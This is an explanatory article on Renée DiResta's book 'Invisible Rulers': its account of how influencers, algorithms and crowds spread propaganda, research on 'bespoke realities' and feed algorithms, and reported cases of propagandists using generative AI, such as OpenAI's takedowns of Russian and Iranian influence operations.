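# Renée DiResta's "Invisible Rulers": its argument about online propaganda, its view of generative AI, and its reception

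## What is the book, and how does it say propaganda now works?

*Invisible Rulers: The People Who Turn Lies into Reality* is a book about online propaganda by Renée DiResta, an American researcher who studies the manipulation of social media. PublicAffairs published the 448-page hardcover on June 11, 2024, and scheduled a 480-page paperback for August 4, 2026. DiResta argues that public opinion now forms through the interaction of influencers, algorithms and crowds. Influencers build a following online by seeming relatable, algorithms rank posts and recommend accounts, and crowds of users react and share. In her view, this system has also split the public into "bespoke realities", in which different groups live by different versions of the facts.

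DiResta came to the subject from outside academia. By her account, she spent seven years as a derivatives trader at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, then worked in venture capital and joined the founding team of a logistics start-up. Her search for a preschool turned her attention to propaganda. In *The online misinformation epidemic, with Renée DiResta* (Kabaservice, 2024), she recalled finding that only about a third of the children at some California schools had had the measles vaccine. In December 2014, measles broke out at Disneyland and spread to more than 120 people in the state. DiResta joined the campaign for a bill to stop parents from opting out of school vaccinations on grounds of "personal belief".

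When the campaign's volunteers went to buy Facebook ads and typed "vaccine" into the targeting tool, it offered them audiences with anti-vaccine interests and none that favored vaccines. DiResta mapped the networks of accounts discussing the subject and found that opponents dominated them, while public health officials were absent. The bill passed in 2015, but when she and her allies described what they had seen at a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) conference, some listeners dismissed it as "just some people online".

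In 2018 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked DiResta to lead an investigation of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that had posed as Americans on social media. A year later she became technical research manager of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. She still held that post when the book went to press, according to The Ink. She left in 2024, as the group broke up under political pressure, and is now an associate research professor at Georgetown University.

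The book has two parts, theory and then cases. According to The Bulwark's *Influencers, Bullshitters, and How We Lost a Shared Reality*, the second half covers the 2020 presidential election, foreign influence campaigns, COVID-19 and the backlash against researchers like DiResta, and ends with proposals for reform. DiResta says her subject is a change in who holds power and influence, and insists that hers is "not a book about social media" (p. 11, quoted in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's review).

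### Why "propaganda"

DiResta took her title from Edward Bernays, a pioneer of American public relations, who wrote in *Propaganda* (1928) that "there are invisible rulers who control the destinies of millions". He meant publicists, advertisers and the people who give politicians their words. He approved of them because he thought a large democracy could not run smoothly unless somebody organized its opinions. He appealed to people as members of a group. A cigarette, for example, sells when people who are like you and whom you admire seem to want one. DiResta sees the same method in influencer marketing, where companies noticed early on that a likable young mother could sell detergent.

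In *Computational Propaganda*, a Yale Review essay from before the book, DiResta used the term "invisible rulers" for the people who control the algorithms and the strategists who are best at gaming them. In the book, as KQED's *How Influencers and Algorithms Undermine Democracy* summarizes it, the rulers are influencers, algorithms and crowds together. The term fits influencers a little loosely, since one with a million followers is not invisible, but the algorithms' selection is still hidden. DiResta told Molloy, in *The machinery of modern propaganda*, that algorithms steer a group's identity and norms without its members being aware of it.

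DiResta revived the old word "propaganda" because neither "misinformation" nor "disinformation" fitted much of what she was tracking. By about 2020 she had come to dislike "misinformation", she told Hendrix (2024) in *Understanding the People Who Turn Lies Into Reality*, an interview for Tech Policy Press, on whose board she sits. Misinformation is false information that people pass on believing it is true, and disinformation is deception that somebody spreads on purpose. Some of what she was tracking was true, or partly true, but slanted, and some of it nobody could yet judge. Early in 2020, for example, the CDC advised the public against masks, people online argued for them, and the official advice later changed. Labelling the arguments for masks "misinformation" in February would have looked foolish by summer.

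DiResta prefers to call the slanted material "propaganda", which she defines as information with an agenda, spread systematically to serve the interests of whoever makes or spreads it. She prefers "rumor" for the unsettled material, meaning an unverified claim that passes from person to person, often because people want to help their community. The distinction matters in practice because a fact-checker can correct a false statement but can do little about a true one chosen for effect, or about a claim whose truth nobody will know for a week. Her definition of propaganda is broad enough that the advertisements her own vaccine campaign ran in 2015 would seem to meet it, and she accepts in the Yale Review essay that activists, companies and the media produce propaganda as well as governments.

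### The rumor mill meets the propaganda machine

In DiResta's account, opinion used to spread through two separate channels, the rumor mill and the propaganda machine. The rumor mill ran by word of mouth. Anyone could start a story, but the book describes medieval villages where one or two residents knew most of the gossip and had an outsized influence on what everyone else thought. These stories seldom traveled far. The propaganda machine ran from the top down, through institutions and mass media that only a few people controlled but that could reach a whole nation. The internet merged the two into a system that ordinary people drive and that reaches as far as the propaganda machine did.

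On the early web anyone could start a blog, but readers had trouble finding it. DiResta writes in the Yale Review essay that this changed in the 2000s, when audiences gathered on a handful of platforms. These companies made their money from advertising, so they needed to keep people on the site. They filled the feed with whatever held attention and added buttons that let users pass a post to all their contacts with one click. A person with no money and no printing press could then reach millions if enough other people shared the post.

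DiResta borrows the idea of explaining propaganda by its incentives from *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's 1988 study of how owners, advertisers and official sources shape the news. The incentives have changed since. Mass media sought a mass audience, she told Hendrix, so it had reason to address the nation as one public and leave out small voices. An influencer can make a living from a much smaller and more devoted following. The new system therefore builds beliefs "not across society but within their respective niches", according to a passage Jonathan Rauch quotes in The UnPopulist's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex*.

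### How the loop runs

DiResta first pitched a general study of modern propaganda. Her agent told her nobody wanted an academic treatise, and over the next few months she rebuilt the project around the influencer, the figure who seemed to her most clearly new.

DiResta sorts influencers into types by how they hold an audience. A Bestie talks to followers like a close friend, a Guru offers them guidance, and a Reflexive Contrarian rejects almost any official account. She also names Entertainers, Explainers, Idols and Generals. Successful influencers come across as relatable and find topics that resonate (p. 51), according to the review in the Bucks County Beacon. The review's own example is the podcaster Joe Rogan, whom it describes as an expert in nothing who is "just asking questions".

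An influencer has to write for both people and software. Few people will see even a moving post if the platform's algorithm ranks it low, so influencers test what helps on each platform, such as adding a picture or a link. One of the book's examples, which DiResta retold to Hendrix, is a man who made comic videos and whom Facebook promoted heavily. He moved on to producing spam videos, Facebook changed what it promoted, and his engagement fell almost to zero. He then went back to working out what the algorithm would reward next.

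Once a post is up, the platform's software ranks it using signals such as clicks, likes and shares, and favors what seems likely to keep each user on the site. It cannot assess whether a claim is accurate. DiResta told Kabaservice that morally strident language does well by that measure of engagement, and that attacks on a rival group do better than most. Other software recommends accounts and communities through collaborative filtering, which offers a user whatever similar users have liked. When DiResta watched anti-vaccine videos, YouTube began to suggest others about a flat Earth and 9/11 conspiracies. The recommendation was correct in a narrow sense, because belief in one conspiracy theory is the best predictor of belief in another. DiResta does not think any ranking is neutral, since even a feed that puts the newest posts first reflects somebody's judgment about what matters.

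Users then act in a sequence that DiResta described to Molloy as "click, contribute, commit". Someone notices a post and reposts it or adds a comment, which friends then see. Having taken a side in public, that person now has more of a stake in the claim. DiResta connects this with the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued in the 1960s that propaganda works best when it invites people to take part, and less well when it tries to transform their beliefs. From Elias Canetti's *Crowds and Power* (1960) she takes a contrast between open crowds, like those on Twitter's public feed, and closed ones, like those in Facebook's semi-private groups: "Twitter made mobs—and Facebook grew cults" (p. 71). She also compares online crowds to a murmuration, a flock of starlings that wheels without a leader as each bird responds to the movements of others (p. 111). A system of this kind can produce a propaganda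 campaign that nobody planned.

Every share also signals the ranking software to show the post to more people. If one account posts a claim and two or three like-minded accounts quickly repeat it, the topic may enter the platform's list of trends, where people who follow none of those accounts will see it.

A small group can now look like a large one, an effect network researchers call the majority illusion. In an invented example (the numbers are not DiResta's), two of ten accounts hold some view. Each of the other eight follows those two and one account that does not hold it. Only 20 percent of the ten accounts hold the view, but 67 percent of the accounts that each of the eight follows do. If the two post about it five times a day and everyone else posts once about something else, ten of the eleven posts that each of the eight sees in a day express the view. Nobody has changed their mind,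 but each of the eight has good reason to overestimate how common the view is, and a person who feels outnumbered may go along or keep quiet.

Influencers learn to do more of what brings them attention, followers and money. At its extreme, this process becomes audience capture, in which followers reward a harder line, the influencer supplies it, and the followers come to expect a still harder one. In The Bulwark's summary of the argument, the crowd usually ends up in control. Bernays's publicist molded the public from behind the scenes, whereas a captured influencer is a public figure who does what the audience wants.

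Finally, the story leaves the platform. Partisan outlets pick it up, and reporters at larger organizations, many of whom spend their days on the same sites, notice it trending. DiResta's Yale Review essay describes their dilemma. If they repeat the claim, it reaches a mass audience; if they debunk it, they may still reinforce it; and if they ignore it, its promoters can say the press is hiding the truth. She sums this up in a maxim that recurs in the book: "If you make it trend, you make it true." The claim is no truer than before, but officials have to answer it and newspapers have to cover it, so for many purposes it has the same effect as if it were true.

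### A rumor from the 2020 election

DiResta's chapter on the 2020 election follows this process through a series of fraud rumors, including Sharpiegate, named after a brand of felt-tip pen. She had watched such rumors spread at the time as a leader of the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project. The Bulwark reports that the project analyzed 22 million tweets containing them.

President Trump had prepared an audience for the rumor by saying for months that mail-in ballots would bring massive fraud, and his campaign had asked supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and collect evidence of it. On election day, November 3, voters in Chicago and in Maricopa County, Arizona, noticed that the Sharpies they got at the polls bled through the paper. Arizona officials recommended these pens because the ink dries quickly and does not smear the counting machines. Some voters feared that the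 machines would reject their ballots, and said so online. The worry was reasonable but mistaken, since bleed-through rarely caused a rejection and election staff could count rejected ballots in other ways. The early posts drew little notice.

Up to this point, the old rumor mill could have spread the story just as well. That evening an Arizona activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman claimed that officials were forcing voters to use Sharpies and that this was invalidating their votes. After Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden later that night, talk of the pens, which had died down, returned as an accusation that the election was being stolen. Users copied the video to Twitter and tagged party officials and famous commentators, begging them to look. One woman in Arizona with few followers got almost 9,000 retweets this way. Some hours later she read a correction on a local news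 site and deleted her posts, but they had already spread.

Influencers took over spreading the claim the next day. Matt Schlapp, a conservative organizer, wrote that Sharpies were "apparently" invalidating ballots in Republican precincts, which let him spread the claim without vouching for it. The president's sons Eric and Donald Jr. also promoted it, and within an hour and a half Twitter users had posted more than 80,000 tweets about the pens, more than in the previous 24 hours. National news organizations published corrections and interest fell. Then, on November 5, the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo listed the pens with three other supposed irregularities in a single tweet, and Eric Trump, quoting her, called on the FBI and the Justice Department to act.

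This sort of thing could attract followers quickly. On November 10, a blogger with 86,000 Twitter followers said that someone had stolen her mother's vote. About thirteen hours later she had 114,000 followers, and Twitter suspended her soon afterward. Her claim had become the center of a theory about fraud through maiden names, for which no evidence ever emerged.

Sharpiegate faded within days, but the Stop the Steal movement kept it among its many claims that the election was stolen, along with stories of dead voters and vote-switching machines. There were so many claims that losing any one of them made little difference. On January 6, 2021, a crowd that included many people who believed the election was stolen broke into the US Capitol as Congress met to certify the result.

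The episode fits DiResta's loop well, but the algorithms' role is hard to determine. Anyone who has the tweets can count who shared what and when, but can't tell from those counts how often Twitter's ranking put the rumor in front of people who would otherwise have missed it.

The rumor's effect on opinions is harder still to establish, because most of those who spread it already supported Trump and many had come to the polls expecting fraud. DiResta acknowledges that working out what really changes attitudes "is very, very difficult". She argues that influencers cannot create trends from nothing and mainly gather their followers and reinforce what they already believe, while algorithms "sometimes" give a nudge. She also considers an idea from Eric Hoffer's *The True Believer* (1951), that mass movements are largely interchangeable and that a person who joins one might as easily have joined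 another. If Hoffer was right, the loop converts rather few people. Its power would lie in helping people who are already angry find one another and in giving them something to do, which is close to what Ellul thought propaganda was for.

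## What does DiResta mean by "bespoke realities", and does research support the idea?

DiResta uses "bespoke reality" to mean a group's own version of the facts, built from the sources, influencers and feeds its members use. She writes in the book's first chapter that the shared understanding of what is true has shattered, and that people can now settle into surroundings "populated with our own preferred facts". The disagreement between such groups extends to the facts themselves. Two neighbors who accept the same measles figures can still argue about whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. If they live in different bespoke realities, they don't accept the same figures, and each can name experts who explain why the other's are wrong.

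DiResta had the idea several years before the book. *Mediating Consent*, a 2019 Ribbonfarm essay that grew out of a talk she gave that year, described "bubble realities", communities with their own norms, media, trusted authorities and facts. It also used the phrase "bespoke realities". The essay began with the journalist Walter Lippmann's 1922 observation that people live in the same world but think and feel in different ones. Lippmann expected experts and the press to bring people into a common world. DiResta argued that no institution still had enough trust to do that. She did not want the old arrangement back, since it had also helped governments mislead the public, as during the Vietnam War.

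Two older terms, "filter bubble" and "echo chamber", overlap somewhat with "bespoke realities". Eli Pariser warned in 2011 of the "filter bubble", in which software quietly personalizes what each user sees, so that two people can type the same search and get different results. An echo chamber is a group of like-minded people, usually one that its members have chosen. The media scholar Axel Bruns, in *Filter bubble* (2019), regretted that journalists and many academics use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters because changing the software may do little for people who have sought out like-minded company.

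A bespoke reality can involve both software and people's own choices, but a group shares it, while Pariser's filter bubble contains one person. The group has its own authorities and its own explanation of why outsiders are wrong. Its members may hear the official version every day and take it as further proof that officials lie. In her November 2025 essay *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta wrote that the filter bubbles of 2011 "still floated atop a mostly shared basis of fact". She thinks much of that basis has since disappeared.

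### How a group comes to have its own facts

Online recommendations often bring followers of different conspiracy theories together. According to a podcast that Molloy quotes, Facebook led DiResta from anti-vaccine groups to others, including ones about QAnon and Pizzagate (a false story about child abuse at a Washington pizzeria), as YouTube had done with videos. Just Security's review of the book, *A Misinformation Researcher’s Guide to the ‘Carnival of Mirrors’*, suggests that this merging of movements helps explain why such beliefs last.

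In a podcast that Facciani summarized in *Bespoke Realities, Invisible Rulers, and the Battle for Truth*, DiResta argued that algorithms may guide people to a group, but that they stay because they feel they belong there and because the group supplies its own experts. In a closed group, most of what members read comes from people who already agree. Over time the belief becomes part of who they are, and they could lose their friends if they changed their minds.

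People in a bespoke reality still need somebody to tell them what is going on. DiResta wrote in the Ribbonfarm essay that people still wanted authority figures and that the internet had only made it easier to claim the role. Influencers interpret events for the group much as newspapers once did for the nation, often while denouncing "the lying media".

### The anti-vaccine movement, from 2015 to COVID-19

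DiResta's main example is the movement she fought over California's vaccination bill. Public health officials responded to its members' stories with statistics. She told Kabaservice that a parent who believes a vaccine injured their child is hard to answer with a list of studies. As a new mother, she also saw paid ads that showed pictures of babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome and claimed that vaccines cause it.

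The bill's opponents looked like the majority online, but polls in the district showed that they were not. DiResta told PBS that this was because so many automated accounts and people from outside California were using the hashtag. She told Kabaservice that her own side concluded it needed automated accounts too, and she began learning how to run them. DiResta also noticed that committed activists were hiding their most extreme claims and talking about "medical freedom" and "parental rights" instead. This won them allies among libertarians and Tea Party conservatives who did not necessarily share their views on vaccines.

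So when COVID-19 arrived, the movement already had experienced influencers and political allies. Official bodies were slow to speak because they wanted to be sure first. Meanwhile, other people gave advice, and some recommended colloidal silver or large doses of vitamin C. Different groups followed different doctors, and what people thought was happening depended heavily on whom they followed. DiResta told Hendrix that many people also kept their doubts to themselves because their own side would attack anyone who disagreed.

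The debate over hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, is an example of a medical question becoming a matter of identity. DiResta's team at Stanford saw doctors and others in Southeast Asia discussing it on Facebook as a possible COVID-19 treatment before most Americans had heard of it. It went viral in the United States in March 2020, when President Trump talked about it. His supporters embraced it, and some of his opponents dismissed it because he had recommended it. After trials found that it did not help much, people elsewhere stopped talking about it, but Americans kept arguing about it.

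DiResta was a party to much of this, and a case history can't separate the effect of the feeds from the effect of the country's polarization. Her idea contains three claims that need separate evidence: people see different information, algorithms cause this separation, and the separation changes beliefs and prevents democratic agreement.

### Do people see different information?

On X, at least, users with different politics see different political posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed, which showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In the chronological feed, conservative posts made up 5.4 percent of the political posts shown to Democrats and 52.4 percent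 of those shown to Republicans and independents.

That is a gap of 47 percentage points in a feed that no algorithm had ranked. In the algorithmic feed the figures were 9.3 and 54.2 percent, a slightly smaller gap of about 45 points. The accounts people followed separated them more than the ranking did. The comparison probably understates the algorithm's effect, though, because the algorithm may have suggested some of those accounts. The algorithm also promoted political activists from each user's own side more strongly.

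These figures describe the political leaning of posts, not how many were false. Feeds also aren't most people's only source of news. Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of US adults said they at least sometimes got news from social media, and a quarter called it their main source. They also review research on Google's search engine and YouTube's algorithms that found little evidence of filter bubbles. The first claim therefore holds for people who follow politics closely on a platform like X, but less clearly for everyone else.

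### Do algorithms cause the separation?

For some years, the best evidence suggested that algorithmic feeds did not make their users more polarized. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable change in polarization or political attitudes, although these users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms.

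Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might come too late to undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, without the company's help, they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. Moving these users to the chronological feed did not significantly change their politics, which matched the Meta result.

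Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one did change their views. Of these users, 25 percent called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched users also gave more weight to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favorably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they made a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

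The likely mechanism is close to the one DiResta describes. X's algorithm showed users fewer posts from news organizations (11 percent of the feed instead of 27) and more from political activists. Some users then followed the conservative activists they found this way. Those accounts would stay in their feed even if they later turned the algorithm off. Recommendations can thus have a lasting effect through users' free choices, which blurs the line between a filter bubble and an echo chamber.

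However, X promoted conservative content to both parties' supporters, so the experiment does not show an algorithm sorting people into opposite camps. Democrats' views barely changed. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the effect, though the sample was too small to be sure. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from those who don't. The experiment also covered only one platform during one summer.

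DiResta's hydroxychloroquine example suggests that bespoke realities have causes besides software. People in Southeast Asia also used Facebook, but the argument there faded once the evidence came in. If Facebook alone could turn a drug into a mark of identity, it should have done so in more places. Algorithms seem to contribute to the separation, but American party politics must explain much of it.

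### Does the separation change beliefs and block agreement?

The shift Gauthier and colleagues found is evidence that a feed can change opinions. They found no effect on party identification or on affective polarization, meaning hostility toward the other party's supporters. Another experiment on X, which directly changed the amount of hostile material in users' feeds, did find an effect on affective polarization.

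*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in 2025, studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. About a tenth of all posts in a typical participant's feed were flagged.

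After three days of normal use, the extension for a week pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each difference to about three years of the long-term rise in US partisan dislike.

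Two degrees is still a small change on a 100-degree scale, and the confidence interval for the warming effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The last survey came a day after the experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues varied how much hostility people saw, but they did not test whether factual beliefs changed or move anyone into or out of a closed group. Their result supports DiResta's complaint about what feeds reward more than it supports her larger claim about separate realities.

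Nobody has run an experiment of this kind on democratic agreement itself, and it is hard to imagine one. The California bill passed despite a hashtag full of opponents, and DiResta cited America in One Room, a project that brought voters together to talk face to face, as a sign that compromise was still possible. But by the time she spoke to Molloy, the anti-vaccine campaigner Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was running the US health department. A group can gain power without persuading the majority if it joins a winning coalition. Kennedy's appointment makes her worry about government plausible, but it resulted from elections and party bargains, and it would be very hard to say how much his followers' feeds contributed.

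### What DiResta would do about it

The book's last chapter, "The Path Forward", proposes several partial remedies. DiResta told Hendrix that she distrusts single solutions because changing one part of the system affects others. She wants laws that would let outsiders see how platforms work, but does not want the government to decide what people may say online. She is more hopeful about design changes, which companies could make without waiting for Congress.

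One design change is friction, a small obstacle that slows a post as it goes viral, such as a prompt to open an article before sharing it. Another is "bridging", or ranking posts higher when people from different groups approve of them. X's Community Notes already uses a version of bridging, showing a user's correction under a post only if contributors with different perspectives rate it well. DiResta said in a talk at Stanford that users could still discuss divisive subjects, but the platform would stop "rewarding the rage entrepreneurs".

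The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives this approach some indirect support. Moving hostile posts lower in people's feeds made them a little warmer toward the other party and did not measurably reduce the time they spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A drop in activity too small for the study to detect might still matter to a company that depends on advertising.

On education, DiResta looks back to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, founded in 1937, which taught Americans to recognize techniques such as name-calling and bandwagon appeals. These lessons work on slanted truths as well as falsehoods, but people may learn to spot the techniques only when the other side uses them.

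DiResta also wants experts to speak early and say plainly what they do not know. In her view, an agency could give its current best understanding and warn that it might change. During the pandemic, her team's Virality Project published a weekly list of the fastest-spreading vaccine stories, partly so that health officials and doctors would know what to answer. A doctor who saw only friends' posts might never learn that strangers believed the vaccines made people magnetic.

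DiResta's most disputed proposal is to give users more control. They could choose their own feeds through "middleware", software from an outside company that ranks or filters a platform's posts. They could also move to decentralized services, where no single owner sets all the rules. She likes Bluesky's custom feeds and the way Reddit lets each community's moderators set their own norms. She admits that on a very decentralized network nobody may be responsible for removing the worst material.

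One objection is that if people choose company that confirms what they already think, more choice could cut them off from other views. A reader made this point under The UnPopulist's review and quoted a passage from the book in which DiResta raises the problem herself. In it, she hopes that most people would not opt for something extreme, but says "we don't know enough yet to have an answer".

Later evidence gives the objection some support. The 47-point gap on X appeared in the feed that depended most on users' own choices, and switching the algorithm off did not bring users' politics closer together. In her 2025 essay, DiResta described a "Great Decentralization" in which people had moved to platforms that matched their politics. She argues for user control mainly to address a different problem, the power of a few companies, or one owner, to decide what everybody sees. Middleware might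 reduce that power and still leave the public as divided as before. Bridging is meant to reduce the division, but a user with full control could turn it off.

The default feed may therefore matter a lot. Most participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. If people generally leave their settings alone, a platform could offer every user a choice and still show most of them a feed that rewards agreement across groups. This default would probably help the people deepest in a bespoke reality least, because they have the most reason to change it.

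## What does DiResta say generative AI changes, and what has happened since?

*Invisible Rulers* describes a system with three parts, influencers, algorithms and crowds, and is mainly about how they spread claims. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly changes how people make claims. In her long conversation with Hendrix about the book, DiResta mentioned generative AI only once, as an example of a technology with cascading effects. She said her team at Stanford had asked how it would affect disinformation, spam and scams, and the work of keeping platforms safe.

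DiResta had been asking such questions since 2020, when the Stanford Internet Observatory got research access to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released two years before ChatGPT. In *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, an interview from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, she recalls that her team quickly saw how useful the model would be to propagandists. She published an article in The Atlantic with GPT-3 as her co-author, and an essay in Wired warning of "deepfake text". She also wrote about the risk with Josh Goldstein, now a research fellow at Georgetown.

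DiResta first argues that generative AI makes covert propaganda cheaper to produce. Covert campaigns needed people to write their posts, and misused slang or copied passages often made the posts look wrong. A language model can write in the style of whatever community the operator wants to reach. DiResta worried about text in particular because it is harder to identify as fake than images or video. Viewers may notice an odd shadow in a fake video, but a two-line comment has very little to examine.

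Even well-written propaganda still has to reach readers. In 2024, after OpenAI and Meta announced that they had caught several influence campaigns, Goldstein and DiResta pointed out that most had had little impact. "Effort isn't the same thing as engagement", they wrote, since fake accounts can exist without attracting real people's attention. In the book's terms, a campaign still needs influencers to take up its claim and a crowd to pass it on. Easily produced text would therefore be of little use to a propagandist unless they already had an audience.

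### The 2023 forecast

DiResta, Goldstein and several co-authors set out the argument at length in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). The paper came out of a year's collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which included a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They define an influence operation as a secret or deceptive attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks. The message can be true, as it can in DiResta's use of "propaganda".

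The authors expected language models to affect who runs these operations, how they run them and what they produce. Lower costs could attract new actors and give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda for hire. Operators could run larger campaigns, tailor messages to individuals, or try new tactics such as chatbots that make their case one on one. The writing could improve where operators did not know the target's language or culture well. It could also become harder to trace, because investigators can search for copied text but a model writes something new each time.

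They were confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but much less sure how. They listed four things that an AI-assisted operation needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that the message actually affects. Better models meet the first need and may help with the last, but they do not provide an audience. They therefore surveyed possible remedies at every stage, including limits on who may use a model, proof that a social media user is human, and media literacy lessons. They did not expect any single remedy to be enough.

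The paper focused on text because machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognize, researchers had studied it less than images and video, and access to language models was spreading fast. In the Georgetown interview, DiResta still called text harder to identify, but she said images, audio and video from newer models are also increasingly hard to recognize as fake, so the reasons for singling out text are weaker than they were in 2020.

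The authors predicted that social media companies would struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless AI developers helped them. Much of what the public now knows about such campaigns comes from OpenAI, which can see what the operators of a ChatGPT account asked for, while platforms and readers cannot. But OpenAI cannot see what propagandists do with models they download and run on their own computers, so the known cases may not be typical.

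### A propaganda site before and after AI

Some of the best evidence on the production of propaganda comes from DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators began using generative AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The range of content also changed.

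This fits the first step of DiResta's argument, although a comparison of one site over time can't rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget or a busier period in the news. If the cost of writing had been the only limit on the site's output, nearly free text should have let it publish far more than twice as much. Perhaps somebody still had to choose the stories and check the results, or perhaps the operators saw no point in publishing more.

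Wack and colleagues tested persuasion in a survey experiment with articles from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were still persuasive, so the operators had increased their output without an obvious loss of quality. The 2023 forecast had raised the possibility that AI would make propaganda *more* persuasive, but this result does not show that.

It also doesn't show that the site changed twice as many minds. A survey shows an article to people who might never have come across it otherwise. The site's total effect depends on how many people read its articles as well as on how persuasive each one is. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a week, each article gets 50 readers, and one reader in 100 changes their mind. The site then changes 50 minds a week. If it publishes 200 articles but the total number of readings stays at 5,000, it still changes 50.

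The experiment also doesn't show what happens when propaganda comes from a chatbot, which, unlike an article, can respond to a particular person's doubts. That might make it more persuasive than anything DCWeekly published, or it might give the reader more chances to notice that something is wrong.

### How far AI-assisted campaigns travel

OpenAI rates the influence operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign reaches into public discussion. Its 2024 report *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* describes early cases in which operators used its models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for accounts, translate texts and fix code. Some generated replies to their own posts, The Decoder reported, but few real people joined in, and none of the operations rated higher than 2.

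On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two operations that got considerably further. OpenAI named the first one Dark Clark. Operators in Russia targeted several Latin American countries, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Using an invented woman called Mia Clark, they controlled a research organization, the Social Research Center, and hired local people to work for it. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research.

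The operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. The Peruvian and Polish press did run stories about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the highest level it had reported. It found possible links to a successor of the network run by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, but could not establish that the same people were responsible. Prigozhin was behind the Internet Research Agency, which DiResta investigated in 2018.

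ChatGPT played a fairly small part in this. The operators mainly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of those reports took credit for events the operators had nothing to do with, so their claims of success are unreliable. The operators did also use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

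The second operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, relied more heavily on ChatGPT. Operators in Iran used it to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. From July 2025 to October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

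That difference is good evidence for DiResta's point about distribution, because the same operators used the same software for both the articles and the comments. The articles had editors and existing readerships behind them, which the comments lacked. The operators probably also took more trouble over the articles, so this is not a controlled experiment. But Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, with those that get into real media outlets tending to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

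A respectable-looking front does not win an audience by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute listed experts and research papers and named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

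The October cases also complicate the book's model somewhat. In DiResta's loop, a claim usually builds up online before the press notices it. Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines went directly to schools and editors, much as a propagandist might have done before social media. In the Georgetown interview, DiResta and Goldstein discuss their research on a related tactic they call deceptive sourcing. For instance, Russian state-linked outlets quoted tweets from journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented. They argue that states that can afford it now combine open channels with covert ones, and broadcasting with social media.

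Production and distribution are also harder to separate than the argument suggests. Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Better text can therefore help a propagandist find an audience, although an editor still has to accept it.

### Eleven stories about Zelenskyy

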